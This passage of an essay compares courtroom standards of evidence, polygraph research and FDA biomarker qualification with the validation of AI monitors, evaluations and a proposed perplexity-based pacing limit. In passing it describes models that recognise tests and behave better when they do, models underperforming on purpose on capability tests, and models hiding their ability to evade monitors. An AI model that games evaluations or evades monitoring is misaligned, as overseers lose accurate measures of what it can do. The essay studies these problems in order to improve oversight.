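Some of the courts' reasons have no equivalent in a lab. A lab has no jury to decide who is telling the truth, and a language model under test has no legal right to remain silent. But a monitor's verdicts can harm people, such as a user who loses an account. Those people have a claim to be told why and to have somebody reconsider the decision, even if the monitor's error rate is low.

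Courts are also an imperfect model because they haven't enforced their own standard consistently. For decades they admitted microscopic hair comparison, in which an examiner judges whether two hairs could have come from the same person. In 2015 the FBI announced the first results of a review of its examiners' testimony, which found erroneous statements in 257 of 268 trials where the testimony had helped the prosecution. Courts excluded lie tests with unknown error rates, often when defendants offered them, but admitted hair comparison when prosecutors offered it. This record casts doubt on judges as gatekeepers, but it also shows what can happen when a method is admitted without testing.

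### What the signal would replace

Excluding a signal means relying on something else, which may be worse. Unaided people are bad at detecting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies with more than 24,000 participants in total, who on average classified 54 percent of statements correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. They recognised 47 percent of the lies and 61 percent of the true statements.

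Later work suggests that people detect lies poorly partly because they consider too many cues. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere et al., 2023) reports nine studies of written statements and interviews. Participants who judged intuitively performed at about chance, but those told to consider only how detailed a statement was could tell lies from truths. Detail is still a proxy signal, and a liar who knows about it can add more.

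The polygraph's laboratory record compares well with these figures, but investigators also have documents, witnesses and alibis, so they need to know what the test adds to those. Researchers call this incremental validity, and the National Research Council found essentially no evidence on whether the polygraph has it. An AI lab can measure it for a new signal fairly easily by comparing reviewers who have the signal with reviewers who don't, on cases with known answers.

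If human reviewers already do a task well, a mediocre signal may only distract them. But if nobody would otherwise read the conversations, excluding a mediocre monitor leaves the lab with no protection. People's poor record at detecting lies is also limited evidence about human graders, because careful graders with access to sources are much better at judging whether an answer is factually correct than most people are at judging whether a stranger is lying.

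### Weak signals as warnings

The monitor described earlier could save a lab a great deal of work, even though less than 1 percent of its flags are right and it would look hopeless to a judge. If it takes two minutes to read a conversation, staff who read at random would need about 333 hours to find each dangerous one, compared with about three and a half hours if they read only flagged conversations.

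A lab can also combine weak signals. Suppose a second check examines the 10,094 flagged conversations and, like the first, catches 95 percent of dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. If the two checks' errors are unrelated, about 90 dangerous and 100 harmless conversations remain, so nearly half of the final flags are real. But if both checks tend to wrongly flag the same things, such as novelists' questions about poison, and the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 harmless conversations remain and fewer than 2 percent of the flags are real.

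The gain from a second signal depends mostly on how much its errors overlap with those of the first, which can't be determined from their separate error rates. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons for combining the polygraph with other screening methods but found no serious investigation of such combinations. A lab that wants credit for using several signals should test them together.

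### Qualification for a stated use

Under a courtroom standard, a lab would decide whether to admit a signal at all, but given the objections, the decision should probably depend on how the lab will use it. Drug regulators already take this approach with biomarkers, which are measurable signs of what is happening in the body, such as a protein in the blood. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) qualifies a biomarker only for a specific context of use, meaning a stated purpose, population and decision. The developer submits a letter of intent, then a plan, and then the full evidence. The amount of evidence the FDA requires depends partly on how much harm a wrong result could do.

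The FDA has qualified kidney volume for choosing patients in trials on polycystic kidney disease, an inherited disorder in which cysts enlarge the kidneys. People with larger kidneys tend to decline faster, so a trial that enrols them can get an answer sooner. Whether a drug that slows kidney growth also preserves kidney function is a separate question. Regulators keep such questions separate because a drug can improve a measurement and still harm patients, as happened when heart patients died on drugs that suppressed their extra heartbeats.

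Once the FDA has qualified a biomarker, any company can rely on it for the stated purpose without proving it again. The process is slow, though, and few biomarkers have completed it. A company can instead ask the FDA to accept a biomarker for a single drug. That quicker route may suit AI labs better, since their models change every few months.

The National Research Council reached a similar position on polygraphs in security screening. It advised that if agencies use them at all, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation, not to action against an employee. It noted that when doctors screen with an imperfect test, either the test is far more accurate than the polygraph or they can follow it with a better one, but no such follow-up test exists for the polygraph.

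US agencies kept using polygraphs after the review. The Department of Energy adopted rules in 2006 that forbid officials to punish an employee solely because of a bad polygraph result or to treat the result as a substitute for an investigation. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors but exempts the government.

No lab or regulator has adopted the scheme in the following table. It is a proposal that applies the FDA's principle to AI signals.

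| Use of the signal | Who bears most of the cost of errors | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | The researchers, who waste time | A check that the result isn't chance, and a record of everything they tried |
| Triage for human review | Users whose harmless conversations staff read, and victims of missed cases | Both error rates on real traffic, an estimated base rate, and a better follow-up check |
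| Published scores | Customers and rival developers | Human grades for every model compared, the exact judge and prompt, and replication by outsiders |
| Release decisions | The public | Realistic test cases, attacks by skilled testers, and independent evaluation |
| Training reward | Everyone who uses the trained model | A trial run, with a measure of the real goal that stays out of training |

Triage leaves the final decision to a person, so it is safe only if that person decides well. A reviewer who sees about 105 false alarms for each real case could dismiss everything and be right 99 percent of the time. The lab should therefore mix known dangerous cases into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Williams criticises New York's legal institutions for calling for careful human review of AI output without evidence of how well such review works.

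A lab should also record what happens after each flag. The National Research Council found that the US agencies that screened employees with polygraphs didn't collect data in a form that could be used to assess the tests' accuracy, so they learned very little about it from their many examinations. A lab that keeps proper records can use a signal for triage while gathering the evidence needed to admit it for a more demanding use.

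Researchers have proposed thresholds such as Goldfarb and colleagues' F1 score of 0.70 for a judge and Cundy and Gleave's 90 percent detection rate for a lie detector used in training. These thresholds don't reflect the harm that a wrong release decision could do, so a lab has no good reason to use them for release decisions.

A lab can also reasonably act on a weak signal when that means being more cautious, but it should demand much stronger evidence before treating the same signal as proof of safety. For example, if a lab investigates a new model because a deception probe gave a high reading, a false alarm wastes a few days of some researchers' time. But if the lab skips the investigation because the reading was low, an error could put a deceptive model into use.

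### What current frameworks ask for

The documents that now govern AI evaluations contain parts of such a scheme. Many leading labs have published safety frameworks. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these frameworks specify dangerous capabilities in advance and explain how test results affect decisions about development and release. The report also describes assessments that closely resemble the real threat. For biological weapons, developers can have novices simulate the core steps, some with the model and some without, and compare their success. This is much slower than a multiple-choice test, but it requires fewer assumptions about how a score relates to danger.

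The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework separates cheap automated evaluations from "deep dives" such as testing by outside experts. The automated evaluations are proxies for a capability, and a high score indicates that a model may have crossed a threshold and needs a closer look. This resembles the advice on polygraph screening, except that a low score can also count as reassurance.

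Labs sometimes test their own evaluations and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns in the model's internal activity that were linked to recognising a test, and in some cases the model then behaved worse. Anthropic could therefore report the model's good behaviour along with evidence that the test had somewhat overstated it.

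The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for evaluations of the most capable models to be sound in their own setting, informative about behaviour outside that setting, and reproducible. It also calls for independent external evaluators, with some exceptions. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and more general. It calls for organisations to show that a system is valid and reliable, document the limits of their results, and assess whether their metrics are appropriate. It also recommends involving people who did not build the system.

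Neither the EU code nor the NIST framework sets a maximum error rate or a minimum number of independent replications for an LLM judge or probe. They are closer to Rule 702's general requirement of reliable methods than to PCAST's specific demand for black-box studies. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, has argued that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role policymakers expect. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and commitments that take effect when a model reaches some level of capability require accurate measurements of that capability.

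### The proposal to pace AI by perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a new signal for deciding when developers should stop making their models more capable. It is a proxy for a model's capability rather than for human judgment, but it raises the same questions.

Labs train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text, and in later training, largely reinforcement learning, it learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token of a text with *n* tokens, then

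perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) · Σᵢ log *p*ᵢ ).

Perplexity is the exponential of the pretraining loss, so the two measures carry the same information. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, supported the idea in a post that called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026)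 points out that the post did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 and published its loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, labs can manipulate it, and a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

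*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind the first point. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general capability.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

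A cap between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 could do far more.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap by predicting the capability of 19 open-weight reasoning models from their perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If the same held for the leading labs, which is uncertain, a cap would slow progress by at most about half. It might slow it by less, because labs would put more effort into everything the cap doesn't cover.

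Perplexity is also easy to make worse on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this, but there are milder versions. Suppose a lab trains a model to assign a probability of one in a billion, instead of one half, to 1 token in every 100. The loss rises by 0.2 and perplexity by 22 percent, but if the tokens belong to words with good synonyms, the model loses very little capability.

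The historical link between perplexity and capability, including the one in Ivanov's data, comes from developers who were all trying to reduce perplexity. A limit on perplexity would give some of them a reason to raise it, so the old data can't show how well the measure would work under a limit. The danger is the same as with a training reward, except that the lab, rather than the model, would learn to exploit the measure.

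Larsen and colleagues still support a limit. They expect auditors to catch blatant manipulation and think developers could improve the standard over time. They think even a temporary slowdown would probably be worth having, although labs could save up improvements and catch up quickly once the cap ended. They also believe an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test set, which would help because each lab now measures loss on its own data.

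Kaplan would add a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to Faisal, Kaplan also wants outside auditors inside the labs. These measures cover more of what matters, but they need the same scrutiny. A lab could train a model to underperform on a capability test, and a model that recognises a monitoring test might hide its ability to evade monitors. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, mentions that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A cap that moved effort into reinforcement learning could therefore increase one risk while reducing another.

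A strict courtroom standard would exclude perplexity as a limit, because nobody has shown that it remains accurate when labs have a reason to manipulate it. But when a court rejects a lie test, the jury still has other evidence, whereas rejecting every imperfect measure of capability would leave labs with no agreed limit. Faisal quotes Kaplan as writing that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". If so, labs could compromise by treating a low loss as a good reason to stop and examine a model more closely, without taking a high loss as evidence that the model is safe to develop further.
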